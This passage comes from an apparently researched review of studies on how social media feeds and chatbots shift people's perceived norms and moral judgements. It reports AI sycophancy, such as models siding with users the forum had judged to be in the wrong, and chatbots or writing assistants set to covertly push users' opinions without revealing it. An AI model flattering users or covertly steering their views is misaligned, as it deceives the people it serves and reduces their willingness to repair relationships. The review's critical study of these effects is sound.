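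Although these users saw more toxic posts, they thought their network was less tolerant of such posts than it really was, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). (The university's announcement quotes Brady as saying the reverse, but it also calls the direction of the error unexpected, which fits Kellogg Insight's version better.) Brady suggests that toxic posts often come with arguments, so users see people objecting and infer that the network disapproves. The objectors may have affected these adults in the same way that a single dissenting child affected the preschoolers who watched others drop balls into coloured tubes.

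Making a behaviour look common doesn't necessarily make it look accepted, which complicates the idea that feeds normalise whatever they show. How accepted it looks may depend on whether people also see objections to it. A feed of short videos that people watch without opening the comments might have a different effect from Bluesky, where people argue in the feed itself.

The study also did not detect the last step of the loop. Over the eight weeks, users with the engagement feed did not post, like or share significantly differently from the others. Kellogg Insight reports that hardly anybody in the study engaged with the charged or toxic posts, because small groups do most of the posting and reacting. Perhaps the loop runs mainly among these heavy users, while everybody else watches them and infers what people are like. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and eight weeks may be too short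 for posting habits to change.

A larger experiment found no such change in beliefs, though it measured beliefs about something more extreme. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,386 people who had installed a browser extension that altered their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds during and after the same election campaign. The researchers tested five algorithms over six months. Most promoted constructive posts or posts likely to interest both parties, and one added news from reliable sources. The algorithms combined didn't detectably change participants' estimates of how much support there was for partisan violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

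### Why some experiments shift attitudes and others don't

Most of the large field experiments measured people's own political attitudes. This is indirect evidence about norms, since somebody can come to dislike the other party more without changing her mind about what most people do. But if feeds couldn't change attitudes at all, they probably wouldn't do much to change people's sense of what is normal either.

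In 2020, Meta worked with academics to alter the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that switched some of these users to chronological feeds for three months around the presidential election. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content. On Facebook, their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, while the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Their attitudes, including hostility to the other party, did not measurably change.

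*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes related experiments that also found no measurable effect on attitudes. One removed all reshared posts from users' feeds, and another cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The reshare experiment also measured how polarised participants thought politics was, which is close to a perceived norm, and found no change. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reported that cutting exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70% had no measurable effect on attitudes.

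In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed how much partisan animosity X users saw in their feeds. During the 2024 campaign, 1,256 users installed an extension that sent their feeds to an LLM. The LLM checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four of them. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of an ordinary feed. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts far down the feed for some users and inserted extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group.

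Exposure to flagged posts fell by 91% in the first group and rose by 23% in the second. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), the first group was 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than its controls, and the second was 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with at least three years of the long-term trend in such feelings in the United States. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the first group's change runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so few can have tailored their answers to please the researchers. The final survey came a day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

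Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm in the summer of 2023 by paying 4,965 Americans to use either the platform's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several current issues than those who stayed on it. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have the same policy priorities as Republicans, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Among people who had already been using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one changed none of these views.

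This asymmetry may explain much of the disagreement with the Meta studies, which could only test removing the algorithm for people who had used it for years. When X users tried the algorithm, some began following conservative activists it had shown them. Posts from those accounts also appear in a chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off doesn't undo its earlier influence. Chance is unlikely to explain the asymmetry, because the group already using the algorithm was about three times as large, so an effect of the same size should have been detectable there.

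A difference between the two groups of users is harder to rule out as an explanation for the asymmetry. Only 24% had been using the chronological feed, which users had to choose for themselves, and they were slightly older and better educated than the others. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such characteristics. But people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also react to it differently when paid to use it.

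The experiments also differed in what they changed. A chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources, so the effects could have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's exposure only to the posts most likely to cause hostility, which may be why their experiment affected feelings about the other party when X's whole algorithm did not. Stray and colleagues' targeted algorithms also had a small effect, narrowing the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees.

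Platforms also differ in how much politics they show. About half of the posts in the X feeds were political, whereas links to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook in 2020. The Facebook figure uses a narrower definition of political content, but the difference is probably real. Facebook also changed its normal ranking around the 2020 election, while the experiments were running, so the comparison group may have seen milder content than usual.

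Feelings about a party may be harder to change than opinions on a recent news story, which people may not have thought much about. Many norms that matter to teenagers, such as what to wear, what to eat or how to treat a girlfriend, are unlike either, and an adult's loyalty to a party after decades of voting is a poor guide to how firmly a teenager holds them.

### What teenage accounts are shown

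All the field experiments above studied adults. To study minors, researchers have mostly relied on audits, in which they set up accounts that behave like teenagers and record what the recommender offers.

The best-known British audit is *Safer Scrolling* (2024), by Kaitlyn Regehr and colleagues at University College London and the University of Kent. They interviewed young people who engaged with radical content online, and used the interviews to create several types of teenage boy who might be drawn to it. They set up a TikTok account for each type, with interests such as loneliness or self-improvement, and watched the videos TikTok suggested over seven days. At first the videos matched the boys' interests, but they increasingly blamed women for the boys' problems. The share of suggested videos containing misogyny, such as sexual objectification or attempts to discredit women, rose from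 13% to 56% in five days.

By the formula above, this would happen if the recommender began showing misogynistic videos about 8.5 times as often, relative to other videos, as it had at the start. A boy who took his feed as a sample of opinion would have gone in less than a week from thinking these views were unusual to thinking most people shared them.

For *Recommending Toxicity* (2024), researchers at Dublin City University set up ten accounts on TikTok and YouTube Shorts as if they belonged to boys and young men. All ten received anti-feminist or other extreme material within 23 minutes, including those used to search only for ordinary topics such as sport or video games. After two to three hours of viewing, such material made up over three-quarters of the recommendations.

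These audits show what a recommender can serve to a certain kind of viewer, but not how many boys have such feeds. TikTok objected that the method used in *Safer Scrolling* did not reflect how real people use the app. The objection is partly fair, since a researcher playing a lonely boy gets no football clips from friends and always stays in character. But the accounts represented boys whom the researchers thought vulnerable, and an average over all teenagers could hide what happens to those boys.

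An audit that uses simulated boys also can't measure a norm, because the simulated boys have no beliefs. School leaders told Regehr and colleagues that misogynistic ideas had spread from screens into school life. Their reports are worrying, but they don't separate the effect of feeds from that of classmates, older brothers or pornography. No published field experiment appears to have altered teenagers' feeds and then measured what those teenagers thought other teenagers did or approved of.

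Schools would be good places to do this, because researchers could compare what pupils think their peers believe with what those peers say. They could ask every boy in a year group, anonymously, whether he thinks it is all right to check a girlfriend's phone, and how many of the others he thinks would say yes. The boys at some randomly chosen schools would then reset their recommendations. If their estimates moved closer to the real figure than those at the other schools, the old feeds had probably been distorting them. Resetting whole year groups would also reduce how much a boy with a new feed hears about other boys' old ones.

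### How much users choose for themselves

A recommender can only work with what users give it, and many people would fill their feeds with people they agree with anyway. In the X data, conservative posts made up 5% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 52% in those of Republicans and independents. The algorithm raised these figures to 9% and 54%. The gap between the two groups was therefore about 45 points, while the algorithm changed each group's figure by two to four points. It made Democrats' feeds slightly less one-sided. On Facebook, Iyer notes, the pages people followed and the groups they joined were more politically divided than their friendships.

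A recommender algorithm matters even when users choose what they see, because their choices are partly a response to it. A system that ranks by engagement may treat a pause over a shocking video as a preference, even though the viewer has not decided that she wants more like it. Following an account is a deliberate choice, but users can only follow accounts they have come across. Gauthier and colleagues looked at X users' chronological feeds, which show posts only from accounts the user has chosen to follow. After seven weeks, the feeds of people who had newly switched to X's algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

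## Persuasion and affirmation: how chatbots shift adults' moral judgements

A recommender system influences people by choosing whose posts they see, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies, often to someone still deciding whether they have behaved badly.

Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house, then stays at home because he is tired. His friend is angry, so he asks a chatbot whether he did anything wrong. The chatbot might argue that people should keep promises even when it is inconvenient, or that all that matters is how much trouble he caused. If he accepts either view, the chatbot has persuaded him. It might instead affirm what he already half believed, that he was right to look after himself. This doesn't give him a new view, but he may then not ask another friend, who would probably have told him to apologise.

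Persuasion and affirmation overlap, because an approving reply usually comes with reasons. The difference is clearest when two people who are quarrelling consult the same chatbot. A chatbot that argues for a fixed view brings their opinions closer together, while one that approves of whoever is typing makes each person surer that the other is at fault.

Persuasion and affirmation can both affect norms, which depend partly on disapproval. Persuasion can change what a person disapproves of, and affirmation can spare them disapproval they would otherwise have faced.

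### Discussing dilemmas with a principled chatbot

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave two chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o opposing moral outlooks. One was deontological, reasoning from rules such as never deliberately harming an innocent person, and the other was utilitarian, reasoning from consequences. The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed the same 20 with a randomly assigned chatbot, judging each dilemma again after discussing it. They averaged about 49 exchanges in total, or two to three per dilemma. Two weeks later, they judged all 20 alone again.

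The scoring deals with an old problem in this kind of research. Somebody who approves of harming one person to save five may care a great deal about the five, or very little about the one. In 2013, the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published a way to separate the two. In ten of the dilemmas the harm does more good than damage, and in the other ten it doesn't. To take an invented pair, a doctor might secretly infect a patient to find a cure for a deadly epidemic, or for a mild rash. Each person gets two scores:

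U = P(reject | harm not worth it) − P(reject | harm worth it)

D = P(reject | harm worth it) / (1 − U)

Each P is the share of dilemmas of that type in which the person rejects the harm. U is high if her answers depend on the consequences. D measures how often she rejects harm when the consequences don't determine her answer, which is why the formula divides by 1 − U.

A woman who rejects eight of the ten harms that aren't worth it (0.80) and five of the ten that are (0.50) has a U of 0.30 and a D of 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71. If a chatbot convinces her to accept one more of the worthwhile harms, U rises to 0.40 and D falls to about 0.67. A single answer therefore changes an individual's scores noticeably, though much of this noise averages out across a group.

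The published averages are standardised, so that zero is close to the overall average.

| Score | When | Rule-based chatbot | Outcome-based chatbot | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (rules) | Before | −0.23 | −0.25 | 0.02 |
| D (rules) | Straight after | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.90 |
| D (rules) | Two weeks later | 0.37 | −0.15 | 0.53 |
| U (outcomes) | Before | −0.18 | −0.24 | 0.09 |
| U (outcomes) | Straight after | −0.34 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
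| U (outcomes) | Two weeks later | −0.33 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Each chatbot raised the score for its own kind of reasoning and had no clear effect on the other score. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, but judging the same dilemmas repeatedly should have affected both groups alike, so the chatbots must have caused the gap between them. Lyu and colleagues describe the later decay as slight, which is fair for U, but the gap in D shrank by about two-fifths in two weeks.

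They also conclude that people had internalised the arguments. The evidence for independence and persistence is good, since participants gave their final answers alone, two weeks after the chat. The evidence for extension is weaker, because the final test used the same dilemmas they had discussed. A participant who remembered a good argument against infecting the patient could repeat the same answer without having become more attached to rules in general. Ten or twenty new dilemmas in the last session would have shown whether participants had become more attached to rules.

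A second experiment partly tested extension. Lyu and colleagues assigned 274 Americans to the rule-based chatbot, the outcome-based one or none, and had them judge the dilemmas. Participants then used a 1-to-7 scale to rate 11 policies the chatbots had not discussed, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. According to the analysis, the rule-based chatbot lowered support for ten of the policies, and willingness to vote for all 11, by raising people's D scores. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect.

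These are indirect effects, which the researchers calculated by multiplying two numbers:

indirect effect = a × b

Here *a* is how much the chatbot raised D, and *b* is how much support for a policy changes with each extra unit of D. For abortion rights, *a* was 0.63 and the indirect effect was −0.52 points, which makes *b* about −0.83. Random assignment makes *a* trustworthy, but *b* is only a correlation among the participants. People with high D scores may oppose abortion for other reasons, such as religion, in which case using a chatbot to raise someone's D score need not change their view of abortion. Comparing average support between the groups would be easier to trust than the indirect effects on which Lyu and colleagues base their conclusion.

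The same chatbot reduced willingness to vote for both abortion rights and the death penalty, so the effect, if it is real, isn't a shift to the left or the right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules worry more about harm they cause than about harm they allow, and so prefer to leave the law as it is. But all 11 policies were new, so the chatbot may simply have made people more disapproving. Including some proposals to keep an existing law would have helped distinguish these explanations. Participants also rated the policies straight after the dilemmas, so the experiment can't show whether their political views were different a week later.

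### Five-minute chats that always pushed towards the middle

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), by Teng, Zhong and colleagues, describes a smaller experiment in Hong Kong that seemed to find that a chatbot's influence can even grow with time. Fifty-three young adults rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, and in another, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot discussed the act and covertly tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts again.

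If the first rating was below 5, the chatbot was instructed to bring up considerations such as irreversible harm or the duties that come with a job. If the rating was above 5, it was instructed to bring up the pressure the person was under or the chance of putting things right. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random. It was instructed never to reveal which way it was pushing.

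| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report enormous effects, which for the stricter view rise from a d of 1.58 straight after the chat to 2.27 two weeks later. These figures can't be right. When the same *n* people give two ratings, and d is their average change divided by the spread of the changes, the test statistic is

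t = d√n

With 26 people, a d of 1.58 would give a t of about 8 and a p-value far below one in a million, but the published p-value is 0.001. That fits if 1.58 is actually the standard deviation of the changes, because the average change of 1.25 points then gives a t of about 4. The other published figures fit the same explanation. Recalculated, d is 0.79 and then 0.65 for the stricter view, and 0.61 and then 0.64 for the more lenient one. These effects are sizeable, but they don't grow. The average ratings moved slightly further in the second fortnight measurement, but by no more than chance would explain.

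There is also a problem with the direction in which the chatbot pushed. An unusually high rating is often partly a fluke, because the person was in a severe mood or misread the scenario, and her next rating will tend to be closer to her average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If *m* is the average rating, *x* is the first rating and *r* is the correlation between first and second ratings, then the expected second rating is

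m + r(x − m)

With an average of 5.5 and a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) between first and second ratings, someone who first answers 7.5 should answer 7.1 the next time, even if nobody talks to her in between. This accounts for most of the drop that the chatbot seemed to cause. Someone who first answers 3.2 should rise only to about 3.7, well short of 4.4, so regression to the mean explains the stricter ratings less well. The row for neutral chats can't show whether regression caused the changes, because it combines high ratings that would drift down with low ones that would drift up.

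The paper's supplement has a better check, which splits the neutral acts into those that people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below. Straight after the chats, neither set of ratings had changed significantly, while the ratings of the acts that the chatbot had argued about had, so the immediate effect is probably real. At the follow-up, the ratings that the chatbot had lowered were still low, which Teng and colleagues take as evidence that persuasion lasts. But the high ratings of the neutral acts had also fallen by then, without any persuasion, so less of the change was due to the chatbot. Working out how much of its effect remained would require comparing the changes from the first rating to the last, which the paper doesn't report.

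The effect also looks smaller on an overall index that combines both directions by expressing each change in the intended direction as a share of the first rating. Straight after the chats, the index averaged 8.7% for the acts the chatbot had argued about and −2.0% for the others. Two weeks later, the averages were 15.8% and 3.0%. The published t-values give a d of about 0.49 straight after the chats and 0.31 two weeks later. Even these values are probably too high, because any drift towards the middle counts as successful persuasion for the acts the chatbot had argued about, while upward and downward drifts largely cancel out for the others.

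The chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the teacher or the manager. The overall punishment index showed a modest effect right after the chats and none two weeks later. This counts against interpreting the result as a change in norms, because norms usually involve some willingness to hold others to them.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the persuasion, but asking them whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds would have tested this more directly. The paper also suggests that persuasion by AI may last longer than persuasion by people, because earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within three days. The experiment doesn't support this suggestion, because it included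 no human persuaders to compare with the chatbot.

### Suggestions while people write

An AI system can persuade people without having a conversation with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early LLM, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to favour either the view that social media is good or the view that it is bad. Both the posts and the writers' answers to a later survey moved towards the assistant's side. Jakesch and colleagues call this *latent persuasion*, because the assistant makes one opinion easier to express without openly arguing for it.

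Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, ran two further experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose assistant made suggestions favouring the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. Reading a list of the assistant's arguments before writing had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their views shifted too.

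The second experiment measured the views of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for convicted criminals, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of participants who had an AI assistant moved towards the assistant's position, while those of participants without one did not. Warning some participants about the assistant's bias beforehand and others straight afterwards did not reduce the shift. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

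The researchers don't know why the suggestions work. People may infer their opinions from what they have just written, or change their opinions to match it. The assistant may also make people think of one side's arguments. That would explain why it influenced people who rejected every suggestion, since they still had to read them, but not why reading the same arguments in a list had a smaller effect. Perhaps an argument is more persuasive when people read it while looking for one.

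Warnings do work in some settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most economists reject. It was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party's sources. This warning gave people a reason to see the chatbot as an opponent, and they could then argue back. People using a writing assistant are focused on their own sentences, and a general warning about bias doesn't tell them which suggestions to distrust.

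In these experiments, the researchers told the AI which side to take. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek without any such instruction. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their views on political questions. One of the models then wrote its own version from the paragraph, from notes for it, or from just a rating of how far the writer agreed. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

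Without knowing which paragraphs involved AI, readers rated the people behind those paragraphs as more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8 points). Most writers disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme. But when Röttger and colleagues warned another group of writers that it tends to do so, the warning didn't lead them to edit more. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't reliably help either.

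This experiment measured how writers came across, so it can't show whether their own opinions changed. But it is relevant to norms because people partly judge what others think from what they write. If many people write with AI, they may seem more certain and more extreme to each other than they are. An engagement-ranked feed can create the same impression by selecting posts, but here each writer has read and approved the text.

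### Approval and the willingness to apologise

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or approve of its user more than is warranted. Early research mostly measured agreement with false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied approval of what users do. This kind of sycophancy is harder to check because there is seldom an agreed right answer.

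Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models approved of people's actions. On general requests for advice, human replies approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. On statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved 47% of the time.

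The paper's headline figure, that AI approves "49% more often than humans", is close to the average of these three numbers, so it seems to be in percentage points. It also depends heavily on how the researchers chose the posts. The human approval rate on the Reddit posts was zero because they picked only posts where the forum had ruled against the poster. For the advice requests and the harmful acts, the rates also leave out replies that didn't clearly take a side. The typical model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, and it approved of the action in most of those 885.

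The experiments with people are stronger evidence of influence. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those with the approving chatbot were 1.04 points (about 25%) more convinced that they had been right and 0.49 points (about 10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's replies more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

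Two other experiments, with 1,605 people, used written scenarios instead of live chats. Participants imagined having behaved badly, read one reply and wrote to the other person in the conflict. The effects were larger, perhaps because people hold weaker opinions about a quarrel they only imagined. A warm, humanlike tone made no difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling them that the reply came from an AI system rather than a person made no difference to these outcomes either, although they trusted the supposed human more. An "AI" label therefore seems unlikely to protect anyone, at least in the written scenarios Cheng and colleagues tested. People who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected.

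The letters people wrote to the other person showed the same pattern, with 75% of those who had received disapproval apologising or admitting fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The man who missed his friend's move may feel justified partly because nobody has made him consider what it was like for his friend to move without his help.

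The experiments had no neutral group, so the percentages compare approval with disapproval. (Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.) The percentages are therefore a reasonable guide to what the man loses by asking a flattering chatbot instead of a frank friend. We can't tell from them whether he would have been better off asking nobody, because disapproval may have caused some of the difference by making people less sure of themselves.

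It is also unclear whether any norm changed. The man could still believe that people who break promises should apologise, and conclude only that his own case is an exception. Cheng and colleagues asked about participants' own conflicts, so their results can't distinguish a person who excused herself from one who had stopped believing in apologies. The researchers could have separated the two by asking participants to judge a stranger who had done what they did. If such excuses became common, people might eventually stop expecting apologies, which would weaken the norm, but an experiment with a single chat can't test that.

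### Whether chatbots flatter more than people do

In a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human side of the comparison. Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026) quotes Meng as arguing that strangers on a forum may be a poor stand-in for the people someone would actually ask, and that humans flatter each other too. The man's other friends might well have taken his side.

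In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single group of humans is the right comparison, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral, and the result held when they used paid online workers instead. They seem right to leave open whether friends would have been more or less critical. Meng's objection weakens the claim that chatbots flatter more than people do, but it hardly affects the experiments, in which approval changed people's intentions regardless of what their friends would have said.

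Good listening can also be mistaken for flattery. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) finds that common measures of social sycophancy are closely tied to receptiveness, which includes acknowledging the other person's view and expressing disagreement cautiously. The study covers replies from humans and from recent models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. A chatbot that says "I can see why you were exhausted" before recommending an apology might therefore get a worse score than a blunt one that gives the same advice.

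With that caution, newer models still seem to favour their users, as Cheng's 11 older models did. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more considerations in favour of the user's position than against it, and the average imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

Individual developers report some improvement. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out those in which people wanted personal guidance. It used software to check these for sycophancy by judging whether Claude was willing to push back and speak frankly. The software found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). After Anthropic changed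 its training, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance.

These percentages are much lower than the 51% on the Reddit posts, but they don't necessarily conflict, because everyone in the Reddit sample was in the wrong, whereas many of Claude's users presumably were not. If half the people asking about relationships were in the wrong and Claude sided with half of those, the overall rate would be 25%. Results also depend on how researchers access a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) finds different levels of sycophancy in consumer apps and in the interfaces that developers use. Researchers often test models through the developer interface, while the man with the angry friend would use the app.

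*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that reducing sycophancy by training a model to push back can lead it to criticise users who did nothing wrong. For example, if a woman who has left a violent partner asks whether she was selfish, the chatbot should say no. The paper also notes that the judgements used as a standard come partly from Reddit users, whose norms not everyone shares. A developer who trains a chatbot to disagree has to decide when users deserve it, and that decision also reflects norms.

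### From instructed persuaders to ordinary chatbots

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI to take a side. These experiments show that whoever writes a chatbot's hidden instructions can shift some users' judgements, often without the users noticing. A government or company with a view to promote could use this finding. The experiments don't settle whether people would be right to defer to such a chatbot.

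The persuasive effect of an ordinary chatbot is harder to estimate. Lyu's participants discussed 20 dilemmas in a row with a chatbot that reasoned the same way every time, which few people do at home. An ordinary chatbot may appeal to rules in one conversation and consequences in the next, depending on how the user phrases the question, in which case its effects would partly cancel out.

Jakesch and colleagues told their GPT-3 writing assistant to argue for one side, but when writers argued strongly for the other, its suggestions began to agree with them. To keep the assistant arguing for its assigned side, the researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. GPT-3 is a very old model, but this tendency resembles the sycophancy that researchers still find in current ones. It suggests that chatbots affirm a user's opinion by default, and that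 getting them to argue steadily against it takes deliberate effort.

An ordinary chatbot could still persuade people who have no firm opinion for it to agree with. If someone asks whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages and doesn't hint at her own view, the chatbot will give whatever answer its training makes most likely.

The affirmation experiments come closer to everyday use. The approving chatbot in Cheng's live chats sided with users about as often as leading products do, and users discussed real conflicts. But the researchers asked about apologies straight after the chat and didn't check whether anyone later made one. Lyu and Teng followed participants for two weeks, but neither used an ordinary chatbot. Lyu's reasoned from a fixed moral outlook, and Teng's was instructed to shift people's ratings.

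## Deference to machine judgement

The persuasion experiments measured how much people's moral judgements changed after they used a chatbot. Most didn't test whether people changed their judgements because they found an argument convincing or because the chatbot had taken a side.

Suppose Maya and Tom have each promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, and a stranger then offers each of them $300. Both ask a chatbot what to do, and both follow its advice to keep the promise. Maya can explain that this was right because her uncle was counting on her laptop and so had stopped looking for another. Tom can say only that the chatbot told him to. If the advice was good, both did the right thing, and their uncles are equally happy.

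The difference between them matters when the details change. If the uncle mentions that his employer has just given him a laptop and that he was buying theirs only as a favour, Maya can see that her reason no longer applies, while Tom has to ask the chatbot again.

Tom deferred, because he adopted a judgement on the strength of an adviser giving it rather than because he saw the reasons for it, whereas Maya was convinced. Trust differs from both because it is an attitude to the adviser. Tom could trust the chatbot for years without asking it about a promise. Reliance concerns what people do. Someone could rely on the chatbot's advice without deferring to it, by selling the laptop to his uncle as advised while privately thinking the promise was silly.

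*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) illustrates deference with a physicist who tells us that matter has more than four phases. We believe it because physicists know about such things. If a friend talks us out of buying a mountain bike by pointing out that we only want to ride to work on a flat road, we can see for ourselves that she is right, even if she knows nothing about bikes. Often we do some of both, and may change our minds partly because of the friend's reasons and partly because she is usually sensible.

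### Moral advice with and without reasons

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain to find out which of these happens when people take moral advice from an LLM. Participants considered everyday dilemmas, including the one about the laptop, and answered on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of it, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than those who read altruistic advice. People considered the philosopher more reliable than ChatGPT, yet the label made no detectable difference to how much the advice influenced them. But this estimate is imprecise. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the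 label could have raised or lowered the advice's effect by about ten points, which is nearly as large as the effect itself.

The second experiment tested whether an adviser's record matters. Its 490 participants first judged a dilemma, then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which gave half of them useful answers and the other half useless ones. When somebody asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible-sounding advice on the original dilemma, and they judged it again. The published regression implies these average changes, where a plus sign means a move towards the altruistic option:

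| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After altruistic advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6 | −18 |
| Useless | +11 | −18 |

People rated the useless adviser terribly, but it was at least as persuasive as the useful one. Children from about age four prefer speakers who have been right before, whereas these adults followed the next piece of advice from an adviser they could tell was bad.

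That could mean they were weighing the advice on its merits, regardless of who gave it. The third experiment tested this with 663 participants, who all used the useful AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish option. One group got the reasons from the earlier experiments, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another got a recommendation without reasons, padded with a restatement of the dilemma. A third got absurd reasons, including a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels.

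The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding good reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, but Landes and colleagues had not predicted this result and advise caution about it. They conclude that people follow moral advice when it "seems good enough", without judging whether the reasons are good. They also cite an independent study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in which justifications did not make ChatGPT's advice more influential in a dilemma about sacrificing somebody.

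The conclusion may be too strong. The published averages imply that people given good reasons moved about 10 points, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the advantage of good reasons over a bare recommendation runs from −1 to 7 points. Good reasons could therefore have doubled the recommendation's effect without the experiment detecting it.

The choice of dilemma matters too. It is easy to see why a person might prefer $300 to $200, so participants could supply the reason themselves when AdviceAI recommended that choice. Some who seemed to defer may have been convinced by an argument they already knew. A better test would use a dilemma in which the strongest consideration is hard to think of, so that people couldn't easily work out the reason for a bare recommendation. Landes and colleagues also measured judgements only immediately after the advice, and they suspect the effects may be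 short-lived.

### Accepting wrong answers

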